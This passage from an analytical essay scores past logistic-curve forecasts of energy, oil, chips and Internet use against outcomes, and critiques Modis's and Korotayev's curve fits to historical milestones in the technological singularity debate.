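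He may have been right about transistors, since atoms have a minimum size and chip factories keep getting more expensive, but the 300 energy fits add no support for that conclusion. Kurzweil's main variable, computing power per dollar, is a capability too, so any ceiling on it would have to be derived from something other than the curve, as Price's ceiling for science was.

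## How logistic forecasts have turned out

Logistic curves have fit past data impressively well. In *Primary Energy Substitution Models*, Marchetti (1975) extended the 1930s trend in oil's share of American energy to 1970, and the result matched the statistics to within 1 percent. As with the IIASA test on data from 1900 to 1920, the outcome was already known. Forecasting future events is a harder test, and the target dates of many such forecasts have now passed.

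### The scorecard

The table covers forecasts from IIASA, Modis's 2012 chapter and two of his later papers, *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (Modis, 2024) and *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (Modis, 2024). He made the forecasts in these two papers in 2019 and about 2022, although both papers are dated 2024. The oldest entry is a 1956 forecast by M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell. The energy figures for 2025 come from the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The other outcomes are based on published statistics from the US Energy Information Administration (crude oil), the International Telecommunication Union (Internet use), the Bureau of Economic Analysis (GDP) and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (AIDS), and on chipmakers' transistor counts.

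| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of US crude oil production | 1956 | 1965 to 1970 | 1970, but production passed that peak in 2018 | Right for 48 years |
| World energy shares around 2000 | 1970s | Oil 25%, gas 52%, coal 10% | 37%, 25%, 25% (in 2025: 33%, 25%, 28%) | Wrong |
| Nuclear share of world energy in 2000 | 1979 | 6% | About 6% (in 2025: 5%) | Right |
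| Oil in West Germany | 1979 | Virtually gone by 2000 | 42% of German energy in 2025 | Wrong |
| "Solfus" (solar and fusion) share of world energy | 1987 | 1% by the mid-2020s | Solar 1.7% in 2025, fusion none | Roughly right |
| AIDS share of US deaths | About 1990 | Levels off at 2.3% in the late 1990s | About 2% in 1995, below 1% by 1997 | Right on the peak only |
| Internet users | 2005 to 2012 | US 72%, EU 67%, elsewhere 33% | Over 90%, over 90%, about 70% | Wrong |
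| Transistors per chip | 2012 | Less than 8 times the 2012 level, by the late 2020s | About 30 times by 2023 | Wrong |
| US GDP growth | 2012 | Slows progressively from 2013 | 2.5% a year in 2013–2024, after 1.8% in 2001–2012 | Wrong so far |
| US crude oil in 2020 | 2019 | 4,055 million barrels | About 4,140 million | Right |
| US crude oil in 2025 | 2019 | 2,900 million barrels | Nearly 5,000 million | Wrong |
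| Renewables overtake nuclear power | 2019 | Late 2030s | By 2024 | Wrong |
| Coal and oil use in 2025 | About 2022 | 332 exajoules | 367 exajoules | 10% too low |
| Solar overtakes wind | About 2022 | Soon after 2024 | 2025 | Right |

### Why the energy picture broke down

The IIASA forecasts failed mainly because coal did not decline and gas did not replace it. Devezas (2008) quotes the energy scholar Vaclav Smil, who wrote in 2000 that Marchetti was wrong to think nobody could influence the system. Smil argued that after the 1973 oil shock "many forces began reshaping the system on a massive scale", and fuels largely stopped replacing one another. Later data support him, since gas has a quarter of the market today, as it did in 2000. The data also count against the IIASA claim that a fuel returns to its trend line after a price shock.

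Supporters of the model were slow to accept this. In 2009 Modis published *Where has the energy picture gone wrong?* In the 2012 chapter, he showed that coal had stayed well above its curve at the expense of gas, but he treated the gap as a source of pressure that environmentalists would probably voice. By 2019 he was calling the old model "unquestionably no longer valid". He also noted that the deviations began in the mid-1960s. The IIASA data ran to 1974 and seemed to fit the curves perfectly, so the curves had started to fail about a decade before the data ended.

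Some national forecasts missed by even more. Marchetti and Nakicenovic projected that by 2000 oil would virtually disappear as a primary energy source in West Germany, Britain, the Netherlands and Belgium. Last year oil supplied 42 percent of Germany's energy, 43 percent of Britain's and more than half in the other two countries. They recognized that cars would need another fuel and suggested liquefied gas, hydrogen or methanol. Fisher and Pry had warned that a substitution may stop before it is complete if part of the market is locked to the old product, and road transport was locked to oil for decades.

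The logistic curve contributed little to the accurate forecast of nuclear power's share in 2000. Official construction plans implied a share of 5 to 10 percent by 1990, and Marchetti and Nakicenovic chose a more cautious 6 percent for 2000 in case of delays. In their model, the share then had to keep rising. A Fisher-Pry line through their estimates of 2 percent in 1977 and 6 percent in 2000 reaches 18 percent in 2025, more than three times the actual share.

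How accurate the solar forecast looks depends on how statisticians count solar energy. Solar panels produced 8.7 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, almost as much as nuclear power's 8.8 percent. The Energy Institute counts the electricity from solar panels, but for nuclear power it counts the reactors' heat, which is about three times the electricity they generate. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* criticizes such measures for inflating the importance of fossil fuels, because they count all the energy in a fuel, including what is lost as heat. By the Energy Institute's count, solar supplies about 1.7 percent of world energy. Counting solar electricity the same way as nuclear, which is how IIASA counted nuclear electricity, would raise that share to close to 5 percent.

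Either way, solar reached 1 percent by the mid-2020s. But the model badly underestimated how fast solar would grow after that. In the IIASA model, a new source takes a hundred years to go from 1 to 50 percent of the market, so its share at first doubles about every fifteen years. Solar output grew by 30 percent in 2025 while total energy supply grew by 1.7 percent, and at that pace solar's share doubles in under three years. In 1975 Marchetti used the hundred-year rule to conclude that neither solar nor fusion could gain a sizable share before 2050. Modis now expects solar alone to supply 26 percent of all energy by then.

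### What Modis's new fits add

Modis replaced the old picture with a new one that starts in 1965. In the 2019 version he grouped coal with oil, and gas with hydroelectric power, and he says the substitution model worked only with this grouping. In the 2022 version he kept coal with oil but separated gas from hydroelectric power. Devezas had preferred to group oil with gas. Each choice has a rationale (Modis's is that coal and oil pollute most), but if a forecaster chooses categories because they produce straight lines, the straight lines aren't evidence for the model.

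In the first version, renewables other than hydroelectric power reach 5 percent of world energy in 2050. In the second, they reach 28 percent. The growth rates are similar, and much of the gap comes from a change in the data. The first version starts renewables at about 1 percent in 2018, while the second has them at 7 percent in 2022. When a source is still small, a forecast of its share decades later depends heavily on how statisticians measure it today.

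Modis also fitted a single logistic to total world energy use since 1860. In 2019 he put its midpoint at 1997, give or take three years, with 90 percent confidence. He moved the midpoint to 2005, well outside that range, after adding three more years of data and using a restated series. His look-up tables allow for random errors in the data points, but not for changes in a statistical agency's definitions.

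Modis's 2022 forecast for coal and oil failed within three years. He extended their share along its trend from 2012 to 2020, a period that ended with the pandemic's collapse in oil demand. In 2025, oil use was 15 percent higher than he forecast and coal use 6 percent higher. His forecast for solar and wind was much more accurate. He expected solar to have 43 percent of the renewables market in 2025 and wind 41 percent, and solar did pass wind in electricity generation that year for the first time, by a similarly small margin. The two technologies compete for much the same investment, and the forecast looked only a few years ahead.

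### American oil

Hubbert's is the most famous successful forecast made with this kind of curve. He reasoned that production from a finite stock of oil must rise, peak and fall, so that cumulative production traces an S-curve. Like Price, he set the ceiling independently of the curve, using estimates of how much oil the United States could recover in total. With a ceiling of 150 billion barrels, he predicted a peak in about 1965, and with 200 billion, in about 1970. Production peaked in 1970 and then fell for most of the next four decades.

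Hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale by cracking the rock, then made large new deposits worth drilling. Production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 13 million. Hubbert had been right about the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time. His ceiling depended on technology, as would any estimate of the maximum computing power per dollar.

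Modis describes shale oil as a "mutation" and gives it its own S-curve. In 2019 he estimated that this curve was 30 percent complete and that production would peak in February 2021, give or take a year and a half, with 95 percent confidence. But shale production was higher in 2024 than in 2021 or 2022, so the peak fell outside his range. His forecast of total crude production in 2020 was 2 percent too low, but the pandemic had cut production that year by about 8 percent. He expected a steep decline by 2025, but actual production that year was about 70 percent higher than his forecast.

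Modis called fracking a mutation only after it had disrupted the old curve. In the 2022 paper, he argues in advance that breakthroughs in artificial intelligence, bioengineering or nanotechnology would leave most of his energy trajectories unchanged, because similar technologies appeared regularly during the years he fitted. By that reasoning, fracking should not have counted as a mutation either, since the oil industry adopted new extraction methods throughout the twentieth century.

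### The forecasts of 2012

Internet use should have been easy to forecast, because the number of users cannot exceed the number of people. But Modis took his ceilings from the fitted curves instead of the population. He suggested that Europeans might use the Internet less than Americans for cultural reasons, just as they own fewer cars. He expected large growth in Africa, China and India, but only after about a decade of slow growth. Instead, the share of the world's people online roughly doubled between 2012 and 2022. The same method would have given a much better forecast with a ceiling near 100 percent of the population.

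Modis cited Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012, as evidence that growth in transistors per chip was slowing. He assumed three more doublings, which would give about 25 billion. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip released in 2023, has 92 billion. The two chips serve different purposes, but the comparison implies a doubling every 27 months, only slightly slower than the two-year doubling that Modis thought was ending. Gordon Moore, who first described the trend, also expected it to end around 2015, and Kurzweil expected it to end before 2020.

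In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil objected that neither example concerned his thesis. He wrote that the number of people doing anything will obviously saturate, and that transistors per chip apply to only one method of computing, whereas his law concerns calculations per second per dollar. Both points are fair, but he also claimed that growth in computing power per dollar was speeding up, which his own later figures do not support.

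The GDP forecast is harder to judge. Modis placed the American economy almost at the midpoint of an S-curve, after which even the yearly additions in dollars should shrink. Instead, the economy added more in the twelve years after 2012 than in the twelve before, though the 2008 financial crisis lowered the earlier total. The growth rate has also been lower since 2000 than in the second half of the twentieth century. GDP may be starting to level off, but much more gradually than Modis's curve predicted, or it may only have moved to a lower exponential rate.

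Modis's best forecast in the chapter was for AIDS. Using data up to 1988, when others were extrapolating exponential growth, he predicted that the disease's share of American deaths would stop rising at 2.3 percent. It peaked at about 2 percent in 1995, and when combination drug therapy arrived in 1996, deaths fell sharply. Modis describes the fall as a second, downward S-curve, but his original fit did not predict it. He attributes the peak to a "subconscious collective concern" that protects society. The curve does not support that explanation over a simpler one, that the number of people at high risk was limited and many of them changed their behavior.

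### Ceilings that came too early

The best-known series of forecasts that predicted a ceiling too early came from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises mainly rich countries on energy policy. In 2009, when the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the agency projected 244 gigawatts in 2030 in its main scenario. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than 2,000 gigawatts by 2025. In its yearly outlooks, the agency repeatedly projected that annual installations would stay roughly level, but each time they rose over the next few years.

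The IEA did not fit logistic curves, and it presented these numbers as scenarios based on existing policies rather than as forecasts. But yearly installations are roughly constant near the inflection point of a logistic curve, so by projecting constant installations, the agency was in effect placing the inflection point in the present, year after year. Logistic fits also tend to place the inflection point too early. The IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* reports that solar contributed more than a quarter of the growth in world energy supply in 2025, more than any other source.

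Forecasters have also missed real slowdowns. In 1977 the International Atomic Energy Agency counted enough reactors operating, under construction or planned to give the world at least 430 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1990, a level the world has still not reached. The slowdown in oil was even clearer. The Energy Institute calculates that world oil consumption grew by 7.8 percent a year before 1973, and that at this rate it would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s, about forty years early. Extending the exponential in 1973 would have missed this slowdown, while Marchetti correctly predicted that oil's share would fall.

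### Which quantities suit a logistic forecast

Market shares have a fixed ceiling, but logistic forecasts of them have still done best where few barriers separate the competitors, as with solar and wind. Energy shares were harder to predict over long periods because cars, power stations and heating systems tied parts of the market to particular fuels, and because policy and new extraction methods changed how fuels competed.

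The best evidence on performance and cost comes from studies that fit a formula to the data up to some past date and check it against what followed. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas this way on the costs of 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A simple exponential decline over time was nearly as accurate.

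None of the six formulas has a floor below which costs cannot fall, so the study did not test logistic curves directly. It does show that formulas without a limit can give useful forecasts over the periods the data cover. The sample probably makes these formulas look more accurate than they are, since people are more likely to keep long records for technologies that succeeded.

Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, modeled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend. Each year it changes by the average rate of improvement plus a random shock. Past shocks carry forward, so the range of likely outcomes widens with every year ahead. They tested the method on 53 technologies and found that it predicted the size of forecasting errors well. A forecaster can use it to express doubt about an exponential trend without guessing a ceiling.

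Expecting improvement to slow too soon can have large practical consequences. Way and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell by about 15 percent a year.

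## Fitting a logistic curve to the milestones of history

Energy shares, oil output and transistor counts each measure a small part of what is supposed to speed up before a singularity. Testing the whole forecast would require a measure of the overall pace of change, which has no agreed unit. Modis proposed measuring it by the time between the great turning points of history. In 2005 Kurzweil used Modis's data as early evidence that change is accelerating towards a singularity, but Modis concludes from the same data that the pace has peaked.

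### How Modis built the list

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined thirteen lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and humanity. One is the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, which compresses all of time into one year. Others come from the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and the Nobel-winning biochemist Paul Boyer, who drew up his list for Modis. The thirteenth is Modis's own. He had begun with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, but critics said the choice might be biased.

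The lists contain 302 dates. Modis sorted them into time buckets that grow wider further into the past, choosing the widths so that each bucket held one cluster of dates. He then gave each cluster a single date, roughly its average. This produced 28 "canonical milestones", running from the big bang to the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. The averaging moves some events a long way. For example, it places the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs at 55 million years ago instead of about 66 million.

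Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of milestones: the thirteen that Modis had averaged into his canonical set, one from Richard Coren's book *The Evolutionary Trajectory*, and the canonical set itself. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), Modis objected that an average of thirteen lists is not a further source. He was right, although removing the canonical set would hardly change the trend.

### From gaps to amounts of change

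Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next milestone. His reasoning is that an event matters more if it changes more, or if its results last longer before something else changes the world again. He then assumes that all the canonical milestones are equally important. If I is that common importance and Δt the gap before the next milestone, the change a milestone introduces is

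ΔC = I/Δt.

The gap after the industrial revolution is 123 years and the one after modern physics is 50, so modern physics counts as having introduced about two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution.

Modis plots these amounts against the milestone's number instead of its date, because on a calendar axis almost everything since the first humans would fall in the last thousandth of the chart. He fits two curves. The first is an exponential, in which each milestone brings 2.13 times as much change as the one before. The second is the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic curve, in which the change per milestone rises, peaks and falls while the total levels off at a ceiling.

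On the exponential, each gap is less than half as long as the last, so infinitely many milestones fit into about 25 years after 1995. In calendar time this is hyperbolic growth, and other researchers have fitted it as such. On the logistic, change peaked in the 1990s and the gaps now grow longer. The table gives the dates from Modis's 2012 chapter. (The 2002 paper put the logistic dates about five years later because it counted from 2000 instead of 1995.)

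| Milestone after the Internet | Logistic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Next | 2033 | 2009 |
| Second | 2078 | 2015 |
| Third | 2146 | 2018 |
| Fourth | 2270 | 2020 |

The logistic fits slightly better, with a chi-square of 20.2 against 28.3 for the exponential. With 27 data points, both scores are about what a correct model would produce, so the test rejects neither curve. If the error estimates were right, the logistic's extra parameter would rarely lower the score by eight points by chance. But the latest milestones appear in only one list each, so Modis had no spread from which to estimate their errors, and he writes that he "arbitrarily" assigned them the average error.

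Modis himself doesn't put much weight on the fit. In 2012 he called the better fit and the position of the last data point "weak arguments", and relied more on how implausible the exponential's forecasts were. In a 2006 review he had written that there were too many uncertainties to take the fits seriously. In that review he also used Kurzweil's "knee" to estimate a peak around 2020, with a new milestone every six months, and said this agreed well with the logistic fit, given how crude both methods were. But the shortest possible gap between milestones on the logistic fit is about 38 years, some 75 times as long.

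### One gap separates the curves

The next table compares the most recent gaps in the canonical list with the gaps that Modis's two fitted curves imply, in years.

| Gap | Canonical list | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance to industrial revolution | 316 | 276 | 210 |
| Industrial revolution to modern physics | 123 | 130 | 108 |
| Modern physics to nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor | 50 | 61 | 62 |
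| Nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor to the Internet | 45 | 29 | 42 |

The exponential fits the first two of these recent gaps better, and the two curves fit the third about equally well. The logistic fits better only for the last gap, from 1950 to 1995, and both of those dates come from Modis's own list. Of the other twelve lists, only Sagan's covers the twentieth century, with a single entry dated to the present.

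A different choice of events would remove the bend. Kurzweil's own milestone list puts the personal computer fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Adding a milestone fourteen years before 1995 to the canonical list would split the 45-year gap into gaps of 31 and 14 years, very close to the 29 and 13 that the exponential fit gives. The evidence for a peak therefore depends on whether the personal computer belongs on a list with nuclear energy, which is a subjective judgment.

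Adding the personal computer as a milestone, however, would extend the exponential only briefly, because the pattern would then require infinitely many more milestones by about 2006. No choice of events could meet that requirement, so the exponential was certain to fail, and we can infer little from its failure about which slower pattern has replaced it.

### Was AI the next milestone?

About twenty years after the original paper, Modis's update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* noted that no milestones had appeared in 2008, 2015 or 2018. He took this as confirmation that the concept of a singularity is unnecessary. The missing milestones count against the exponential, but they do little to support the logistic, because any slower pattern would also have had no milestones in those years. Modis had also written in 2012 that the exponential's end date could easily be off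 by more than twenty years. If so, it was too early to call any milestone missing. The missing milestones also don't refute Kurzweil, who expects growth rates to stay finite.

The update to the logistic forecast suggested that the milestone of 2033 might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts AI on its own as a milestone comparable to the Internet and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than forecast. AI's progress up to late 2026 makes it hard to argue that he was wrong to count it.

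AI's milestone comes 28 years after the Internet's, which is closer to the logistic forecast of 38 years than to the exponential forecast of 13. But the 2002 logistic curve cannot produce a gap much shorter than 38 years, even at its peak rate of change. So by Modis's own measure, the pace of change kept rising after the date when he said it had begun to fall.

He responded by fitting a new curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He drew them from 128 events supplied by Sagan, Boyer, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, with a few additions from scientists he consulted. He judges the fit mainly by R², the measure he had criticized Kurzweil for using, but he also checks the slope and intercept, which guards against the flaw he had pointed out. The curve now places the next milestones in 2050 to 2052 and 2085 to 2092.

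The new fit puts the peak three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI, or around 2016, while the old one put it around 1990. The peak moved forward by about 26 years in the 23 years between the two papers, as one would expect if logistic fits tend to place the inflection point near the present. In the new data, each gap between milestones is shorter than the one before, all the way from fire to AI, so the decline appears only in the part of the curve that Modis extrapolated.

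The answer also depends on how one dates AI. A neural network won a major image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the present wave of progress. Dating the milestone to that year would make the gap 17 years, closer to the exponential's 13 than to the logistic's 38. Modis's rule is to date an event to when society began to feel its impact, which supports 2023. He doesn't apply the rule consistently, since he dates the sequencing of the human genome to 1995, five years before scientists announced a first draft.

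It is just as unclear where one milestone ends and the next begins. If the advances of 2026 count as a new milestone, the latest gap is three years, far too short for either of Modis's logistic curves. If they belong to a broad cluster that also includes robotics and bioengineering and centers on 2033, his original forecast may still prove right. He allowed for such a cluster in the update and then split it in two, with AI in 2023 and bioengineering and nanotechnology around 2050. Both groupings are defensible, but a forecast is weak if the forecaster can choose between them after the event.

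The gaps since the industrial revolution, which are 123, 50, 45 and 28 years, also roughly fit an ordinary exponential in calendar time, a curve that Modis didn't try. On this curve, the pace of milestones doubles about every eighty years and never peaks. The next milestone would come in the mid-2040s, only a few years before Modis's date, and the one after that in the mid-2060s, about twenty years or more before his. Four gaps are far too few to establish such a curve, but they show that the data can be fitted without a peak. They don't support Kurzweil's claim either, because he has the rate of paradigm shifts doubling every decade.

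Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, places AI at the top of the curve and expects it to add more complexity than the Internet did. He is more cautious about the method than before. He calls it a heuristic and says the future course of the acceleration is "an open question", but he also describes the descent as inevitable.

### What the list-makers put in

A more basic worry is that the acceleration comes from how people chose the milestones on their lists. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier asked in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000) whether such trends amount to joining dots between arbitrarily selected milestones. Kurzweil replied in 2005 that the trend does not depend on his selection, because lists from many sources show the same smooth acceleration. He argued that their disagreements over dates and events only make the plotted trend line thicker.

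This answer is weakened because the lists are neither independent nor complete, as Modis himself acknowledged. His own list drew on the other twelve, and Boyer's came without dates, so Modis supplied them. Another source was a biology professor's class assignment. Most lists cover only the part of the timeline in the compiler's specialty, so a milestone in a list of fossil apes may be much less important than one in a history of the cosmos.

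Sagan's list, the only outside list that reaches the twentieth century, shows no acceleration over the last 5,000 years. This is probably an effect of his calendar, in which one second stands for nearly 500 years. He names about one event for each of the last few seconds, so his final eleven entries, from the first dynasties of Egypt to the present, are 400 to 500 years apart. The evidence for recent acceleration therefore comes mainly from Modis's own entries.

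Even independent lists could share a bias, because their authors all look back from the same present. In an afterthought to the 2012 chapter, Modis asks whether there has been any acceleration at all. People know and remember recent events better than old ones, which he says would "by itself" be enough to explain the exponential pattern. His example is an acquaintance who told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet. Modis later recalled that the book's editor had objected vehemently to the passage.

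A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that list-makers give equal attention to each tenfold step back in time, naming three events from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on. Each gap between events would then be shorter than the one before it by a factor of 2.15, even if history had moved at a constant pace. The factor in Modis's exponential fit is 2.13. The pattern in the lists is therefore no evidence that the acceleration is real, though the match doesn't prove that it is an illusion.

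The buckets strengthen the effect, because buckets that widen at a steady ratio, with one milestone in each, will tend to produce dates that follow an exponential, however they were chosen. Modis allows one milestone per bucket, whether the bucket spans decades or hundreds of millions of years. The Cambrian explosion and the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles merge into one milestone, while the twentieth century gets two after modern physics. Modis says his choice of buckets was not arbitrary, because the clusters were visible when he plotted the dates in other ways.

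In 2025 Modis replied to his own afterthought. He argues that if one selects only a handful of supremely important events, they are likely to remain important. He adds that the curve's shape depends mostly on the milestones since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten a major turning point in so short a period.

His reply addresses forgetting better than the opposite error, overrating what is new. His latest list puts social media in the same milestone as AI, although in 2012 he doubted that people would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He also says that people immediately recognized the importance of most milestones. Yet in 2012, the year of the image-recognition result that started the AI boom, he saw no obvious candidate for the next one.

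In his reply to Modis's chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (edited by Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), Kurzweil also wrote that his law concerns only computing power per dollar. If so, the milestones illustrate his thesis, but it does not depend on them. This protects his forecast from most objections to the lists, but it also means the lists cannot add much to the case for a singularity.

### Equal importance and a symmetrical universe

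The method depends heavily on the assumption that the milestones are equally important. Modis defends it by saying that only the greatest events make the canonical list, so their importance should be broadly similar. Under this assumption, however, the "change" a milestone introduces is just the inverse of the gap that follows it, and nobody has measured how much anything changed. The gap after the origin of life is 1.9 billion years. By the formula, the milestone that groups nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor therefore introduced about 42 million times as much change as the origin of life.

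The formula also makes a milestone's contribution to complexity depend on when the next milestone arrives. Because AI arrived ten years early, the calculated contribution of the Internet in 1995 was more than a third higher than forecast. Modis therefore cannot calculate a value for AI until the next milestone arrives.

Kurzweil pointed out that shorter gaps between milestones don't always mean greater complexity, because some milestones are mass extinctions, which destroy complexity. Modis replied that extinctions make room for new species, so the world is more complex by the next milestone than it was before the extinction. This may be true of the extinctions in the record, but Modis thereby concedes that the formula measures something other than an event's immediate effect.

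A logistic curve is symmetric about its midpoint, so if change peaked in the 1990s, the gaps between milestones should lengthen at the same rate as they once shrank. Modis put the big bang about 15 billion years before that peak, and concluded that the universe will end in roughly another 15 billion years. He noted that this is not far from the 5 billion years astronomers give the solar system, but the universe can outlast the solar system. In 2025 he described the universe's final state as one that follows the evaporation of its black holes, which would take vastly longer than 15 billion years.

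The curve's symmetry comes from the formula, since no data exist for its second half. If the forecast for the far future is wrong, a defender could keep the forecast for the next century by saying that the curve need not be symmetrical. That would mean giving up the claim that one law has governed change since the big bang, which is what made the long record seem relevant. Modis already gave up much of that claim in the 2025 study by starting with fire.

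The law is also open to doubt at the start of the record. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, finds that cosmic evolution slowed down for a few billion years after the big bang. Modis's list doesn't show this slowdown because it puts the big bang "and associated processes" into one milestone. The first particles, atomic nuclei and atoms formed at ever longer intervals, so listing them separately would begin the record with a long deceleration.

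### What would cap the total?

A logistic fit also needs a reason for growth to stop. In 2002 Modis compared milestones to a species competing for a limited resource, and he identified that resource as the system's final complexity. But the final complexity is the ceiling itself, so the comparison doesn't explain why there is one. In *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity* (2015), Culpepper similarly complains that Modis never properly identifies the constraint. Modis does cite the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who argued that a network with too many connections loses its ability to adapt. This could explain why growth would stop, but neither Modis nor Kauffman has shown how close human society is to that point.

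Modis's recent papers rely on an analogy with cream poured into coffee. The cup is easy to describe at first, when the cream floats on top, and again when the two have mixed completely. It is most complex in between, when the cream forms swirls. Modis suggests that societies also pass through a peak of complexity as disorder increases. But a cup of coffee can be treated as a closed system, while the Earth receives a constant supply of energy from the Sun. Even if the analogy holds, it gives no date for the peak.

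The most concrete constraint he suggests is slowing population growth. On his logistic fit, the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997. His complexity curve peaks 23 to 25 years later, about the time a newborn needs to grow up and start contributing. He accepts that this does not prove causation, and the date of the complexity peak comes from the fit that is in question. Still, his argument depends on a constraint of this kind, and a shortage of new minds would slow innovation for as long as new ideas have to come from people.

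## Reading the same milestones as a hyperbola

Modis's exponential grows with each successive milestone. The same fit is a hyperbola when plotted against calendar time, and it becomes infinite on a date set by the gaps between milestones.

### From shrinking gaps to a finite date

Suppose that each gap is q times as long as the one before, where q is less than 1. If the next gap lasts Δ years, all the gaps still to come add up to

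T = Δ + qΔ + q²Δ + … = Δ/(1 − q).

There are infinitely many gaps, but their sum is finite. In Modis's fit, the change per milestone grows by a factor of 2.13, so q is 1/2.13, or 0.47. Modis gives the gaps after the Internet as 13.4 years, then 6.3, 3.0, 1.4 and so on. Dividing 13.4 by 0.53 gives 25.3 years, so if we count from 1995, the dates converge in 2020. (The slightly different fit in the 2012 chapter gives 2021, although Modis writes there that change would become infinite shortly after 2022.)

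Rearranging the formula gives Δ = (1 − q)T, which means that the next gap is always the same share of the time left, here 53 percent. The pace of change, in milestones per year, is 1/Δ. If t* is the date on which the milestones converge, then

pace = C/(t* − t), where C = 1/(1 − q).

For Modis's fit, C is about 1.9. The growth is hyperbolic: the pace doubles whenever the time left halves, and its rate of increase quadruples with each doubling. It looks exponential on Modis's chart only because he spaces the milestones evenly, which gives the last few days before t* as much room as billions of years of early cosmic history.

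### Korotayev's two fits

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted the hyperbola directly to calendar dates. He took the inverse of each gap as the pace, then searched for the t* that gave the best fit. He did this for Modis's canonical milestones, leaving out the big bang, and for a second list by Alexander Panov, a physicist at Moscow State University.

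| Series | Fitted pace, milestones per year | R² | Date of infinite pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov | 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |

Korotayev drops the exponents because they are so close to 1. His equation for the Modis series then gives a rate of about one milestone per century 200 years before 2029, and about one per millennium 2,000 years before 2029.

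An exponential in calendar time fits the Modis series far worse, with an R² of 0.28 (Korotayev 2025, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*). Korotayev finds it odd that Kurzweil called the pattern exponential. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used a hyperbola to explain the mathematical meaning of a singularity, only a few pages after charts of milestones that trace the same shape.

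Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, proposed that the great upheavals in the history of life follow a regular mathematical pattern. His fullest list has 20 events, from the origin of life to the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991. He and Modis worked without knowing of each other and shared no sources, and their lists have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev doubted both lists until he found that nearly the same equation described them. He had some reason to expect a hyperbola, because he had fitted similar equations to biological and social evolution in earlier work with Leonid Grinin and others.

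The high R² values overstate how closely the milestones follow a hyperbola. On an exact hyperbola, the time left until t* divided by the gap to the next milestone would be the same at every milestone. In the Modis series, this ratio varies from about 1.3 to 3.0. R² is still close to 1 because the fit uses logarithms and the pace rises more than a hundred-million-fold, so errors of a factor of two barely lower it.

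The data also only weakly constrain the exact date. Moving t* to 2010 or 2050 affects only the last few milestones and leaves the ratios within almost the same range. Panov's own method, in which each phase is 2.67 times shorter than the last, put the date at 2004. Korotayev also mentions that in 1909 the historian Henry Adams calculated a date of 1921 in one version and 2025 in another.

The agreement between two such different lists may not be evidence of a law. The tendency to favor recent events, which Modis himself suspected, could give any list this shape, with t* near the date it was compiled. Panov and Modis both compiled their lists within a few years of 2000.

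In his 2024 paper, Korotayev fits the mirror image of this curve to the early universe, where the pace falls in inverse proportion to the time since the big bang. The fit is even closer (R² = 0.999996), and he sees a deep symmetry between the two processes. But events spaced by a roughly constant factor in time since the big bang would also produce such a curve, so we need to know whether the spacing comes from physics or from which events cosmologists consider worth naming.

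### A turning point instead of an explosion

Korotayev does not expect the pace of change to become infinite. He interprets t* as a sign of an inflection point, after which change will slow down over the long term. He thinks the slowdown had already begun by the early 1970s, decades before the fitted date.

The milestones cannot confirm this. Korotayev's equation for the Modis series puts the milestone after the Internet in about 2012, followed by others in about 2020, 2024 and 2027. If AI is a single milestone dated to 2023, as Modis now counts it, the pace has fallen well below the curve, but counting AI as several milestones could bring the pace roughly back to it. Even if the pace has fallen below the hyperbola, it could still be accelerating, since an exponential eventually falls below a hyperbola too.

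The physicist David LePoire reaches a similar conclusion by dividing the record into nested stages. In *Potential Economic and Energy Indicators of Inflection in Complexity*, he distinguishes three phases: the evolution of life, which began about five billion years ago, of humans, about five million years ago, and of civilization, about five thousand years ago. Each phase is about a thousandth as long as the one before. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* divides each phase into about six smaller transitions, each roughly three times faster than the last. Six threefold increases multiply to 729, close to a thousand, so the transitions and the phases describe the same acceleration.

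If the sequence continued, the next phase would last five years and the one after that two days, which LePoire considers clearly too short. He suggests that the three phases are the first half of one large logistic curve, so three more would follow at a slowing pace. His reasons for expecting a slowdown include costlier energy, limited natural resources and fewer fundamental discoveries in physics. These are better reasons than the symmetry of the curve, but none of them shows that the midpoint is now.

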